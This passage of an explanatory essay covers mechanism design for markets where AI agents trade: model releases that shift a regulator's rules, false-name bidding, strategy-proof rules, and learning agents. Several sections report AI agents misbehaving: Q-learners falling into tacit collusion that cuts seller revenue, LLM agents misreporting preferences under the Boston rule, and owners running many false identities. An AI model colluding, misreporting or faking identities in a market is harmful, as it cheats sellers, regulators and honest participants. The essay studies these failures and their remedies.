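If the rules stayed the same, Alice would switch to the new model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator can get 0.990 by telling each agent how much the other loses from delay, so it changes that rule and keeps the rest. Both owners then choose models that were already on the list, but the new model's release still leaves Alice 0.03 better off and Bob 0.04 worse off.

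Shapira and colleagues call a release a Poisoned Apple if the regulator switches rules, one owner gains while the other loses, and neither uses the new model. The switch matters because new rules can lead to an outcome that was not previously available. If the rules stay the same, the release could remove some equilibria, as the third format did, but any equilibrium in which nobody uses the new model already existed before the release.

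The paper describes the release as a way for Alice to manipulate the regulator. The middle row of the table makes that less convincing, at least in this example. Alice would gain 0.02 from the release even if the regulator did nothing, and the regulator's change of rules adds only 0.01. Bob would lose 0.10 if the regulator did nothing, and the change spares him more than half of that loss. A promise by the regulator never to change its rules would not have deterred Alice, and would have left Bob worse off. Banning Gemini 1.5 Pro would have restored the original outcome.

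The differences in fairness are also small. If every game ended in the same split, a score of 0.976 would mean about 58–42 and 0.990 would mean 55–45. In the January version, after the release, the second-best rules scored 0.988, which is 0.002 behind the best. The GLEE paper gives a margin of error of about 0.006 for the effect of rules on fairness in bargaining. A regulator relying on these data could easily pick the wrong rules, and Bob's payoff depends on which it picks.

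### How often it happens

Shapira and colleagues simulated more than 50,000 releases by starting with lists of two to 12 models and adding one of the remaining models. Among the releases that raised one owner's payoff and lowered the other's, up to about three in ten were Poisoned Apples. They made up a smaller share of all releases, since many releases helped both owners, hurt both or changed nothing.

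More often, after 43% to 53% of releases, the old rules were no longer the best ones. This finding holds even if nobody tries to manipulate the regulator, and it is a good reason to review a market's rules when important models come out. But the old rules may have been only slightly worse than the new best set, because a tiny difference in score is enough to change which set ranks first.

The number of simulated releases makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all of them reuse the same 169 pairings of models (counting who moves first) under 28 sets of rules. On average, each pairing has only about 25 recorded games per set of rules in bargaining, 16 in negotiation and 10 in persuasion, and these are spread across dozens of combinations of stakes and other conditions.

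The simulated releases also don't follow the order in which the models actually came out. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model added to Alice and Bob's market, is older than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already on the list. Developers usually release a model because it is better or cheaper than existing ones, at least for some purpose. A model added without regard to date is probably more likely to go unused, so the simulations may overstate how common Poisoned Apples would be.

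### Why the power to ban a model can backfire

The August version also considers a regulator that can ban models as well as choose rules. In bargaining under the fairness goal, allowing one ban raised the Poisoned Apple rate from 25.0% to 40.6%, even though the regulator could use the ban on a new model that caused trouble.

A new model can change a market's rules when the regulator can ban only one model and is already using that ban. Suppose it has banned model X to keep bargaining fair, and model E is then released. If X would do more harm than E, the regulator has to keep X banned and leave E available. It may then need different rules to stop Alice from using E, and those rules can favour her even if she never uses it.

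Shapira and colleagues give a more general explanation based on the number of choices. With four models and eight sets of rules, a regulator that cannot ban models has eight choices both before and after a fifth model is released. If it can ban one model, it has 40 choices before the release (eight sets of rules, each with no ban or one of four bans) and 48 after. The best choice after the release can then be very different from the best choice before it, so the owners' payoffs can diverge more.

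The rate peaks at an intermediate number of bans and then falls. With enough bans, the regulator can remove the new model and keep its old bans, so a regulator allowed one more ban with each release could always restore the earlier outcome.

A regulator that predicts equilibria correctly can always choose to ban nothing, so having the power to ban never lowers its fairness score, either before or after the release. But the fairest choice can move money from one owner to the other, and the score does not depend on what each owner had before.

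### From the simulation to real markets

Alice and Bob can deal only with each other, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. In a larger market, Bob could limit his loss by switching to someone else if bargaining with Alice became less profitable. Switching might not remove the effect altogether, because a new model becomes available to everyone in Alice's position at the same time.

The regulator's measure of fairness is also questionable, because GLEE scores a failure to agree, which leaves both sides with nothing, as perfectly fair. A regulator that cared only about this score could favour rules under which talks break down. That didn't happen to Alice and Bob, whose payoffs add up to 0.98 after the switch, but it could affect the rates across thousands of simulated markets.

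Unlike a real regulator, the regulator in this analysis also knows the payoffs from every pair of models under untried rules, and it changes the rules before anyone uses the new model. A less informed regulator would probably wait for results. It would change the rules after seeing Alice use Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bob earn less, and Alice would then drop the model. If the regulator later noticed that nobody was using the model and restored the old rules, Alice would start using it again. A Poisoned Apple could therefore occur without a fully informed regulator, but the new model would be in use for a while first.

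Shapira and colleagues also add each model to the list themselves and attribute the release to the owner who gains, so nobody in the simulation decides whether to release a model. An actual developer would have to predict the regulator's response and the new equilibrium, then weigh a gain like Alice's 0.03 against the cost of the release. Most developers sell to both sides of a market and earn money when people use their models, so they have little reason to release one that will go unused. The strategy makes more sense for a firm that trades in the market itself and can add an option cheaply, perhaps by persuading a platform to support an existing model.

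There is some evidence from real trades that the choice of model affects who gets the better deal. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had versions of its Claude model buy and sell real belongings for 69 of its employees. It ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it randomly assigned each person either the stronger Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, where the median price was $12.

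Owners often didn't notice which model served them better. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This is a problem for the deployment game, which assumes that owners know. If many can't tell, they may not switch models when the rules change, which would make the regulator's predictions wrong.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books. Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Neither project tested what happens when an organiser changes the rules in response to a new model.

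An experiment could test directly for the Poisoned Apple effect. The organiser would make an extra model available on randomly chosen trading floors and set the fairest rules it could find on every floor. The effect would be present if adding the model changed the organiser's rules and shifted gains from one side to the other, even though nobody used the model.

Showing that a new model's release changed the rules of a commercial marketplace would require records of which model each agent used, what each side earned and when the rules changed, along with a similar marketplace where the model wasn't available. Proving that someone released the model to change the rules would be harder, because investigators would need to show that the releaser had a stake in the side that gained and expected the rules to change.

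## Rules that remove the advantage of more copies or more skill

An owner can try to gain an advantage without a new model by entering several copies of one agent under different names, or by paying for an agent that predicts its rivals better. Whether either works depends on the rules. Under a strategy-proof mechanism, an agent cannot gain by misreporting its preferences. A false-name-proof mechanism goes further by making truthful reporting under a single identity a dominant strategy, even for an owner who could use several.

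### Bidding under false names

The VCG rule, which charges each winner the loss its presence causes everyone else, is strategy-proof but not false-name-proof. Suppose two items, A and B, are for sale. A rival offers 8 for the pair and nothing for either item alone. You value the pair at 6, so if you bid honestly you lose. You could instead register two agents under different names, one offering 7 for A and the other 7 for B. Their offers total 14, so they win both items. The first agent pays 1, because without it the rival would have won the pair, worth 8, and with it the other bidders get only the 7 that your second agent reported. The second agent pays 1 for the same reason, so you get a pair worth 6 for 2.

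This works because the rule counts your second agent's bid of 7 as a benefit to somebody else, which lowers the first agent's price. The items go to a bidder who values them at 6 instead of to the rival, who values them at 8, and the seller collects 2 instead of the 6 the rival would have paid.

Splitting is also risky. If a third bidder had offered 6 for A alone, your agents would have paid 6 and 1, a total of 7 for a pair worth 6. But a dominant strategy has to be best whatever the others do, so one case in which splitting is profitable is enough to show that VCG is not false-name-proof.

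*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes a variant of false-name bidding in which the bidder abandons one of its names after the auction. One bidder offers 100 for items A and B together, and another offers 40 for A. A third values only B, at 20, and would lose by bidding honestly. It instead offers 100 for A under one name and 60 for B under another. Both names win, at prices of 40 for A and 0 for B. The bidder then ignores all messages to the first name and keeps B for free. A deposit of more than 20, forfeited on default, would make this unprofitable. A deposit might also have discouraged Ucom, which defaulted on several of its winning bids for an Australian television licence.

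### Why no efficient rule is immune

In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) proved that no rule for auctioning several items together can both be false-name-proof and always give the items to the bidders who value them most. The numbers from the example above are enough to show why.

Suppose such a rule exists, and the rival still offers 8 for the pair. Two separate bidders, one who wants only A and one who wants only B, each value their item at 7. They should win, since 14 is more than 8. If one bidder's value were only slightly above 1 and the other's were still 7, both would still have to win, and the 1st would pay no more than its value. So the rule can't charge a bidder with a value of 7 more than about 1, or that bidder would claim the lower value.

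Suppose the two bidders are replaced by one who values each item at 7 and the pair at 14. This bidder should win both items, but it could pose as the two bidders and pay about 2. To remove the incentive to do so, the rule must charge it no more than about 2 when it bids under one name.

Finally, suppose you are the bidder and value each item at 3 and the pair at 6. The rival should win. But if you claim to value each item at 7, you win both and pay about 2, so you gain by lying. The rule is therefore not strategy-proof, which contradicts the starting assumption.

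The difficulty comes from items that are worth more together than apart. Yokoo and colleagues also found that VCG is safe if a newcomer adds less to the total value when more bidders are already present. Auctions of identical units meet this condition if no buyer values an extra unit more than the one before. In Varian's example with three units, the first buyer won two for 13. If it had bid 10 for one unit under one name and 8 for another under a second name, each name would have paid 7, for a total of 14. However, sellers often auction items together because some bidders need a combination, such as computing time and the data to use it on.

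### What immunity costs

The simplest false-name-proof rule is to sell all the items as one bundle in a second-price auction. Bidding under a second identity can then only raise the price a bidder pays. But the winner gets every item, which is wasteful when different bidders want different ones.

The Minimal Bundle rule, which Yokoo introduced in 2003, can divide the items among several bidders. Offers are taken from highest to lowest, and each bidder gets only the items it needs, if they are all still available. Each winner pays the highest offer from anyone else whose wanted items overlap with its own. In an example from Conitzer and Yokoo, one bidder offers 100 for A and B, and another offers 80 for C and D. Three others offer 70 for B and D, 60 for C, and 50 for A. The first bidder wins A and B and pays 70. If it bid under two names, it would pay 50 for A and 70 for B. Splitting into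 several names never helps because the bidder then pays the sum of the separate prices instead of only the largest.

The loss can still be large. Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, proved that with $m$ items, a false-name-proof rule can guarantee at most

$$\frac{2}{m+1}$$

of the best possible total value. The proof covers rules that don't randomise, treat all items alike and meet one further condition that the existing false-name-proof rules satisfy. Suppose there are nine items. One bidder offers 10 for all of them, another offers just under 10 for a single item, and eight more offer just under 5 for one each of the rest. Selling the items separately would create a value of nearly 50. Any rule covered by the proof either gives everything to the first bidder, for a value of 10, or has no positive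 guarantee at all. Selling everything as one bundle guarantees only $1/m$, which is 11% with nine items instead of 20%.

These worst cases may be rare. If items are only moderately more valuable together, then even when bidders use false names, VCG guarantees a fixed fraction of the highest possible total value in equilibrium, regardless of the number of items. A designer who cares mainly about efficiency may therefore do better to keep VCG and tolerate some false names.

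Voting offers less room for compromise. Conitzer and Yokoo report that when there are two options, the best false-name-proof rule is to pick an option if every voter supports it and otherwise toss a coin. Under this rule, a coin toss would decide even a 100-to-1 vote.

### Making identities costly, or checking them

All of these results assume that extra names are free. If they cost something, a designer can do better. In a voting rule that Conitzer and Yokoo describe, each option wins a tied vote with a probability of 50%, and each vote of lead adds one percentage point. An extra vote is then worth at most 1% of what winning is worth to the voter, so nobody will buy an identity that costs more than that. If identities cost more than 5%, each vote can add five points, and a lead of ten votes settles the matter. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) extends this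 approach to markets where participants trade bundles of goods, and examines which identity costs would deter them from splitting. (A Sybil is a false identity.)

The designer can also wait until the bids are in and then check only some of the identities. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer assumes that an owner with several names can prove its identity for only one of them, since using the same documents twice would expose it. If the designer checks both winners in the two-item auction, you can answer for only one of your agents. The designer removes the other, and your remaining offer of 7 loses to the rival's 8. In a vote of 60 to 40, checking 41 of the winning voters is enough if all 41 respond. In general, the designer must check at least two names in any set that could belong to one owner who gained by splitting.

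AI agents make false names easier to create and harder to screen out. The puzzles that websites have long used to keep out software don't help in a market where the legitimate participants are software too. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that new protocols let agents register and trade without a central operator's permission, so an owner can create many identities cheaply. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes giving each person at most one basic credential and tying every agent to a person, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner. A designer could then treat those agents as one bidder. A marketplace could also limit the number of agents per owner instead of the total. A company might still get around the limit by registering agents in its employees' names, unless the law required it to declare them.

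### Making strategic skill worthless

Second-price rules remove the reward for outguessing rivals, and that reward can be large. In the earlier first-price example, where two bidders with values between 0 and 10 each bid half their value, a bidder gains 1.67 on average. An agent that could predict its rival's exact bid would bid slightly more whenever that bid was below its own value. It would gain 2.92 on average, as long as the rival still bid half its value. Its owner would therefore pay up to 1.25 per auction for the prediction.

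School admissions show who benefits when a rule rewards strategy. Boston used one such rule to assign more than 75,000 pupils between 1999 and 2005. Each school first filled its places with pupils who had ranked it first, in order of priority, and only then considered pupils who had ranked it second. A pupil who failed to get a popular first choice could therefore find the second choice already full. Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, give an example with three pupils and three schools that have one place each. With names added, the pupils' true preferences are:

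| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dana** | B | A | C |
| **Eli** | B | C | A |
| **Finn** | A | B | C |

School A gives priority to Eli, then Dana, then Finn. School B gives priority to Finn, then Eli, then Dana. If everyone ranks the schools honestly, Eli gets B, Finn gets A and Dana gets C. Dana can do better by ranking A first, because she has priority over Finn there. Finn then loses A, and Eli has already taken B, Finn's second choice. Finn ends up at C, his last choice, even though he has the highest priority at B.

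In 2005, Boston voted to switch to deferred acceptance, a rule under which schools assign places only provisionally until the process ends. Suppose all three pupils rank the schools honestly. Dana and Eli apply to B, which keeps Eli. Dana then applies to A and displaces Finn, who applies to B and displaces Eli, who goes to C. Dana still gets A, Finn moves up from his third choice to his second, and Eli drops from his first to his second. Honest ranking is a dominant strategy for pupils under this rule, so families lose nothing by not strategising.

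Pathak and Sönmez prove that, in equilibrium under the old rule, honest pupils in effect lose priority to strategic ones, and that every strategic pupil does at least as well in the best equilibrium of the old rule as under deferred acceptance. This may explain why the leader of a group of about 180 well-informed parents who met to discuss ranking tactics opposed the change. Other families were hurt by not knowing these tactics. Nearly 20% of pupils ranked two oversubscribed schools as their top two, and the old rule left 27% of those pupils without a place at any school they had listed.

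The new rule, deferred acceptance, would still be useful if every family had a skilled AI adviser. When all pupils are strategic, each of them does at least as well under it as in any equilibrium of the old rule.

A strategy-proof rule does not help everyone who lacks skill, though. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) found that in large markets where schools sort pupils into a few broad priority groups, many honest pupils would prefer the old Boston rule and many strategic ones would prefer deferred acceptance. An honest pupil can benefit from the old rule if cautious families avoid the pupil's favourite school.

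### Removing the reward for speed

In financial markets, an agent can profit from being slightly faster than its rivals. Stock exchanges usually process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose public news raises a share's value to 10.05 while someone's offer to sell at 10.00 is still open. The first agent to accept the offer gains 0.05 per share, and an agent that arrives a microsecond later gets nothing. As with the first-come marketplace licences, traders will spend heavily to be first. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) cites a privately built $300 million communications link as an example.

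*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then carries out all the trades at one price. A one-millisecond speed advantage matters only when news arrives so late in the interval that the slower agent misses the auction. This happens about 1% of the time with 100-millisecond intervals and about 10% of the time with 10-millisecond intervals.

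When both agents respond in time, they compete on price instead of speed. They have to outbid each other for the cheap shares, which pushes the price towards 10.05, so the gain goes to the seller rather than the fastest trader. The seller may also have time to withdraw the old offer. Romero notes that this removes only profits from public information that traders see at the same time. An agent that analyses a company's accounts better than its rivals can still profit from doing so.

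### Matching markets run by language models

Strategy-proof rules remove the advantage of skill only if agents report their preferences honestly. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested this with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each trial, five agents on one side of a market sought matches with five on the other, such as job seekers with companies. The agents either negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds or submitted rankings to one of five central mechanisms. The researchers used three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries) and five sets of preferences, and ran each combination 100 times with each model. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to misreport strategically.

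A match is stable if no two agents would both rather have each other than their assigned partners. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86% of trials in every condition. Pairing negotiators at random in each round produced them in at most 60% of trials, but this is a weak baseline because an agent may not meet its best partner in time. When agents on the proposing side could choose whom to approach, the rate was usually below 70%, but it reached 99% or 100% in three conditions with simpler preferences.

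On two sets of preferences from an earlier experiment with human subjects, the models also reported truthfully 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% for people. Under the old Boston rule, which can reward misreporting, the models often misreported and usually got the same partner or a better one, sometimes leaving another agent worse off. If a market keeps a rule that can be manipulated, manipulation may therefore increase when language models replace people.

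### Rules that are hard to see through

Agents may not recognise that a rule is strategy-proof. Hoshino and colleagues also tested top trading cycles, a rule in which each applicant points to its favourite company and each company points to its highest-priority applicant. Whenever the pointers form a loop, the applicants in it get the companies they pointed to and leave, and the process repeats. Honest ranking is a dominant strategy for applicants under this rule, but Gemini was typically honest only 70% to 90% of the time. It was honest more often under a rule that is not strategy-proof. In some conditions with job seekers, top trading cycles produced an efficient match less than half the time.

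Averaged over all the conditions, including free negotiation, agents told the truth slightly but significantly less often when the task was framed around job seekers than around pupils or parents, although the underlying problem was the same. Some agents named the mechanism and its dominant strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither. They had probably learned this from published work on matching, so their honesty might not carry over to a newly invented rule. Hoshino and colleagues suggest publishing explanations of a mechanism so that future models can learn how it works.

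The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard in 2017. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at the point where an honest player and a dishonest one would first act differently, the worst outcome of honesty is at least as good as the best outcome of any alternative. A sealed second-price auction doesn't meet this standard. Suppose an item is worth 10 to you. If you bid 10, you might gain nothing, whereas if you bid 9, you could gain 10 if nobody else bids. To see that bidding 10 is never worse, you need to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

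The auctioneer could instead raise the price gradually until only one bidder remains. If the item is worth 10 to you, leaving while the price is below 10 brings you nothing, and staying until it reaches 10 can never bring you less, so you don't have to think about your rivals. People make fewer mistakes in this kind of auction, which is called obviously strategy-proof, and *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found that language models also bid closer to the theory in such auctions.

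### Advantages in information

Even an obvious rule can't remove the advantage of knowing more about the item itself. So far, each bidder has known what the item is worth to it. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows the exact amount. Suppose it is worth 10, and five agents estimate its worth at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. If each bids its estimate in a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays 11 and loses 1. The winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the most, a problem called the winner's curse, so bidding your own estimate is no longer a dominant strategy.

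*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a 2026 study of competition between people and AI, tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek in common-value auctions. Software took the place of the human bidders, either simulating human behaviour or playing the equilibrium strategy. When their valuations were high, the language models bid below those valuations but still too much, and so suffered from the winner's curse. Feedback on past results reduced the problem. The equilibrium strategy was sometimes not the best reply to such aggressive bidding, and it was even less reliable in larger auctions and under greater uncertainty. Because no people took part, the study can't show how they would adapt to such opponents, but it does show that a designer can't safely use equilibrium alone to predict a market that mixes people and AI.

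Now suppose that one agent has inspected the item and knows exactly what it is worth, while a second agent has only an estimate. In a second-price auction, the informed agent bids the item's true value. The other agent can win only by bidding more, and then it pays what the item is worth, so it cannot profit however skilfully it bids. The seller could remove the informed agent's advantage by publishing an inspection report, but not by making honest bidding that agent's dominant strategy.

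### Trade between two agents

When one buyer deals with one seller, a designer can't have everything even if both agents are perfectly rational. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if each side's value is private and either could be the higher, no mechanism can meet all four of these conditions:

- the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more
- both sides report truthfully in equilibrium
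- neither expects to lose by taking part
- nobody has to subsidise the trade.

VCG, for example, needs a subsidy. If the buyer values the item at 9 and the seller at 5, the buyer pays 5 and the seller receives 9, so somebody else has to provide the remaining 4.

A fixed price avoids the subsidy and is strategy-proof, since each side only has to accept or refuse. But it prevents some worthwhile trades. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the price is 5. A seller who values the item at 6 will refuse to sell, even if the buyer values it at 9. On average, the two sides realise only 75% of the possible gains.

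If the buyer and seller each name a price and trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's price is higher, they can reach an equilibrium that captures about 84% of the possible gains, the most any mechanism can achieve here without a subsidy. But the buyer then usually offers less than the item is worth to it and the seller usually asks for more, so an agent that predicts the other side's price well has an advantage again. A designer who removes that advantage by fixing the price gives up about 9% of the possible gains in this case. This trade-off eases in markets with many buyers and sellers, where each has little influence over the price and the lost gains shrink towards zero.

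## Why learning agents may not play the strategy a rule makes best

A strategy-proof rule makes honesty a dominant strategy, but an agent that learns by trial and error may never discover this. It plays whatever has worked well so far, and it has seen results only for the actions it has tried, against whatever its rivals were doing at the time. If it tried a worse action under more favorable conditions, it can keep choosing that action even though honesty would do better in every case.

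### How two learners fall into step

Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza give a detailed account of this failure in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. Two owners have 2 each and decide whether to pay it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor $g$, between 1 and 2, and the owners split it equally even if only one of them paid in. If both pay in, each gets $2g$. If neither does, each keeps 2. If only one pays in, that owner gets $g$ and the other gets $2 + g$. With $g = 1.8$, and with paying in called cooperating, the payoffs are:

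| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3.6, 3.6 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| **A defects** | 3.8, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Defecting brings A 0.2 more whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so defecting is a dominant strategy.

Each owner now leaves the choice to a Q-learner, which picks at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimated value. These agents don't remember each other's moves, so they cannot punish or reward them. Yet in simulations with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they learned to defect only when $g$ was low, and cooperated most of the time when $g$ was high.

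Suppose both agents are cooperating. Occasionally one of them tries defecting and earns 3.8, so its estimate for defecting slowly rises and eventually passes its estimate for cooperating. If A switches to defecting first, B earns only 1.8 from cooperating. B's estimate for cooperating then drops, and it soon defects too, so both earn 2.

At this point, A's estimates might be 3.6 for defecting and 3.5 for cooperating. If each payoff moves an estimate 5% of the way toward that payoff, earning 2 for two rounds lowers the estimate for defecting to 3.44. A has hardly tried cooperating in the meantime, so that estimate is probably still 3.5, and A goes back to cooperating. B's estimates change in much the same way, so B goes back at about the same time, before either agent has learned how little it earns by cooperating with a defector.

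Each agent has in effect compared defecting together with cooperating together. To find its dominant strategy, A would have to compare its two actions while B's action stayed the same, but A's record contains too few such cases. The agents experiment independently and never communicate, but their estimates move together because each agent's payoff depends on both actions. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link spontaneous coupling.

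More experimenting would break the link. To work out how much more, Banchio and Mantegazza treat the updates as tiny and very frequent, which turns a random path into a smooth one, and assume that both agents start with the same estimates. Coupling can then last only if $\varepsilon$ is below

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

At $g = 1.8$ this threshold is about 0.67, so the agents would have to choose at random in about two-thirds of rounds to be sure of learning to defect. Studies of Q-learning in games usually set $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 or less. At 0.1, the same analysis implies that coupled agents prefer cooperating about 99% of the time. Below the threshold, some starting estimates still lead to defection. If the two agents start with different estimates, their paths become chaotic, although simulations give similar averages.

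Cooperation benefits everyone in this game, but in an auction it reduces the seller's revenue. Banchio and Mantegazza also simulated two advertisers in second-price auctions for three search keywords. Each advertiser always bid its true value, and a Q-learner chose only which auctions it entered. Entering all three is a dominant strategy. In 18 of 50 runs, however, each agent learned to stay out of the auction for its rival's brand name, which raised each advertiser's expected payoff per round from 0.3 to 0.6.

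### Feedback on actions not taken

Coupling arises because the agent updates its estimate for the action it currently favours almost every round and rarely updates the others. If A could update both estimates every round, then whenever both agents cooperated, it would move its estimate for cooperating towards 3.6 and its estimate for defecting towards 3.8, the amount it would have earned by defecting. When both defected, the targets would be 1.8 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. The estimate for defecting would end up higher and remain so.

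Banchio and Mantegazza prove that an agent which learns about all its actions at the same rate will learn its dominant strategy, whatever algorithms the other agents use. If that strategy is sometimes only as good as another, the proof also requires that the other agents never completely stop playing any of their actions.

A designer can't rewrite the owners' agents but can change the feedback they receive. Banchio and Mantegazza call a strategy-proof mechanism learning-robust if, from some point on, every learning agent estimates that the truthful report has the highest value. They propose telling each agent after every round what each alternative report would have earned it. Publishing everyone's reports would give agents this information but might help bidders collude. The least revealing feedback that works is a menu, which lists the outcomes the agent could have had and the price of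 each.

When one item is for sale, the menu is a single number, the lowest bid that would have won. Google already sends this number to bidders in its display advertising auctions. If a search engine sells two advertising slots under the VCG rule, each bidder needs two prices. Suppose the top slot brings 100 clicks and the lower slot 80, and the highest rival bids are 5 and 3 per click. The lower slot would cost an agent 80 × 3 = 240, and the top slot would cost 240 + 20 × 5 = 340. If a click is worth 4 to the agent, it gains 320 − 240 = 80 from the lower slot or 400 − 340 = 60 from the top slot. An honest bid of 4 wins the lower slot, and the agent can work out from the two prices that no other bid would have done better.

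### When feedback isn't enough

In a second-price auction, a rival may well stop using some of its bids. Suppose an item is worth 10 to one bidder and 6 to the other in every round. The first bidder's agent soon bids above 6 every time. The second agent then loses with any bid up to 6, so even full feedback shows that bids of 2, 4 and 6 all earn nothing. If its bids end up averaging 4, the winner pays an average of 4 instead of 6.

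Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, prove that when agents use a standard no-regret algorithm, the runner-up can fail to reach its honest bid however many rounds they play. Apart from some degenerate cases, this holds for all truthful auctions that don't randomise, as long as the eventual winner learns at least as fast as the runner-up. If the runner-up learns faster, it does reach its honest bid in a second-price auction.

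Their remedy is to add enough randomness that every bid can affect the outcome. For example, in one round out of a hundred, the auctioneer could choose a bidder at random, draw a price between 0 and 10, and sell at that price if the bid is at least that high. An agent that bids 4 for an item worth 6 then misses a profitable purchase whenever it is chosen and the price falls between 4 and 6. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that learners converge on honest bids if an honest bid is strictly better than every other bid.

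Because of the randomness, the item sometimes goes to the wrong bidder, which causes the seller a loss. The seller can reduce this loss by randomising heavily at first and then switching to an ordinary second-price auction. The total loss over $T$ rounds then grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $T^{3/4}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of about 32,000.

### Rules that react to past reports

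The seller has to fix the date of that switch without looking at the bids. If a rule changes in response to reports, agents that look ahead have a new reason to lie, even if the rule is strategy-proof in any single round.

In *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning*, Huh and Kandasamy (2024) describe a seller who sets each round's price using earlier reports. Suppose the price is 6 and the item is worth 10 to you. If you report honestly, you gain 4 per round, or 12 over three rounds. If you report a value of 3 in the first round, you go without the item, but the seller may conclude that 6 is too much and charge 3 from then on. If so, you gain 7 in each of the other two rounds, for a total of 14.

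In their solution, the seller uses a learning rule on which any single past report has little influence, so an agent gains little by lying early. In randomly chosen rounds, the seller instead uses a mechanism that punishes lying, which cancels out the remaining gain. Honest reporting is then a Nash equilibrium, a weaker guarantee than a dominant strategy because it assumes that the other agents are honest too. The more weight agents give to the distant future, the more it costs the designer to keep them honest.

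### Sellers that exploit learners

Agents that don't look ahead won't lie to influence later prices, but a designer who knows how they learn can exploit them. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies learners that almost always choose the action with the highest total payoff so far, as many standard no-regret algorithms do.

In their main example, with the amounts multiplied by four, a buyer values an item at 1 in half of all rounds, at 2 in a quarter and at 4 in a quarter. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most 1 per round on average, or 1,200 over 1,200 rounds. Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges 4.

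The buyer's agent keeps a separate record for each value. In rounds where the item is worth 2, buying gains the agent 2 while the item is free and loses it 2 afterwards. Its total from buying stays positive until the end, so it keeps paying twice what the item is worth. Where the item is worth 1, buying gains 1 and then loses 3, so the agent stops after 200 rounds of paying. The seller collects 800 in those 200 rounds, when the agent always buys, and another 800 in the last 400, when it buys half the time, for a total of 1,600. A more elaborate scheme can bring in almost 2,400, the items' full value to the buyer.

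This buyer has no regret in the technical sense. In the rounds where the item was worth 2, its gains and losses from buying added up to zero, the same as if it had never bought. The definition is too weak a test here because it compares the buyer's results only with those of a single fixed action.

Braverman and colleagues describe a better algorithm that also checks, for each value, whether the agent would have done better by copying its own behaviour at lower values. When the agent valued the item at 2, for example, it would have gained by stopping at the point where it stopped when its value was 1. The seller can do no better against this algorithm than by setting the best fixed price. Never bidding more than the item is worth protects an agent less. In the same example, the seller can still earn 1,400 from such an agent by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it later.

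### Owners who misinform their own agents

An owner can also gain by giving a learning agent false information. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses two firms that sell the same product. In its example, scaled up here to whole numbers, the price is 120 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 60 to make. Each owner reports a unit cost to its own no-regret agent, and the agents then choose quantities over many rounds.

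| Cost that owners declare | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both 60 (the truth)** | 20, 20 | 80 | 400, 400 |
| **First 45, second 60** | 30, 15 | 75 | 450, 225 |
| **Both 48** | 24, 24 | 72 | 288, 288 |

When the first owner claims a cost of 45, its agent produces more than it should at the true cost. But the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the first owner gains more from this than it loses by overproducing. An agent given the true cost would never overproduce in this way, because it responds only to what the rival produces and doesn't consider how the rival will respond in turn. Each owner has the same incentive to understate its cost, and in equilibrium both claim a cost of 48. They earn less than if both had been honest, although customers pay a lower price.

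Kolumbus and Nisan prove that even an owner with a dominant strategy can gain by lying to their own agent if committing to a different strategy would draw a better response from the other side. Their companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), finds that owners can gain by misreporting their values to their own agents in second-price auctions, while reporting honestly is a dominant strategy in first-price auctions. Usually the second-price rule is the one that encourages honesty.

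In the earlier auction, such a lie could be profitable. If the owner who values the item at 6 tells its agent that it values the item at 12, that agent wins every round. The rival's agent always loses, so it has no reason to bid all the way up to 10. If the rival's agent bids less than 6 on average, the lying owner profits, and the item goes to the owner who values it less.

### Designing for a no-regret agent

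In *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020) look for rules that work even when the designer knows little about an agent except that it learns well. They also drop the standard assumption of a common prior, which is that the designer and the agent agree on the probability of everything uncertain.

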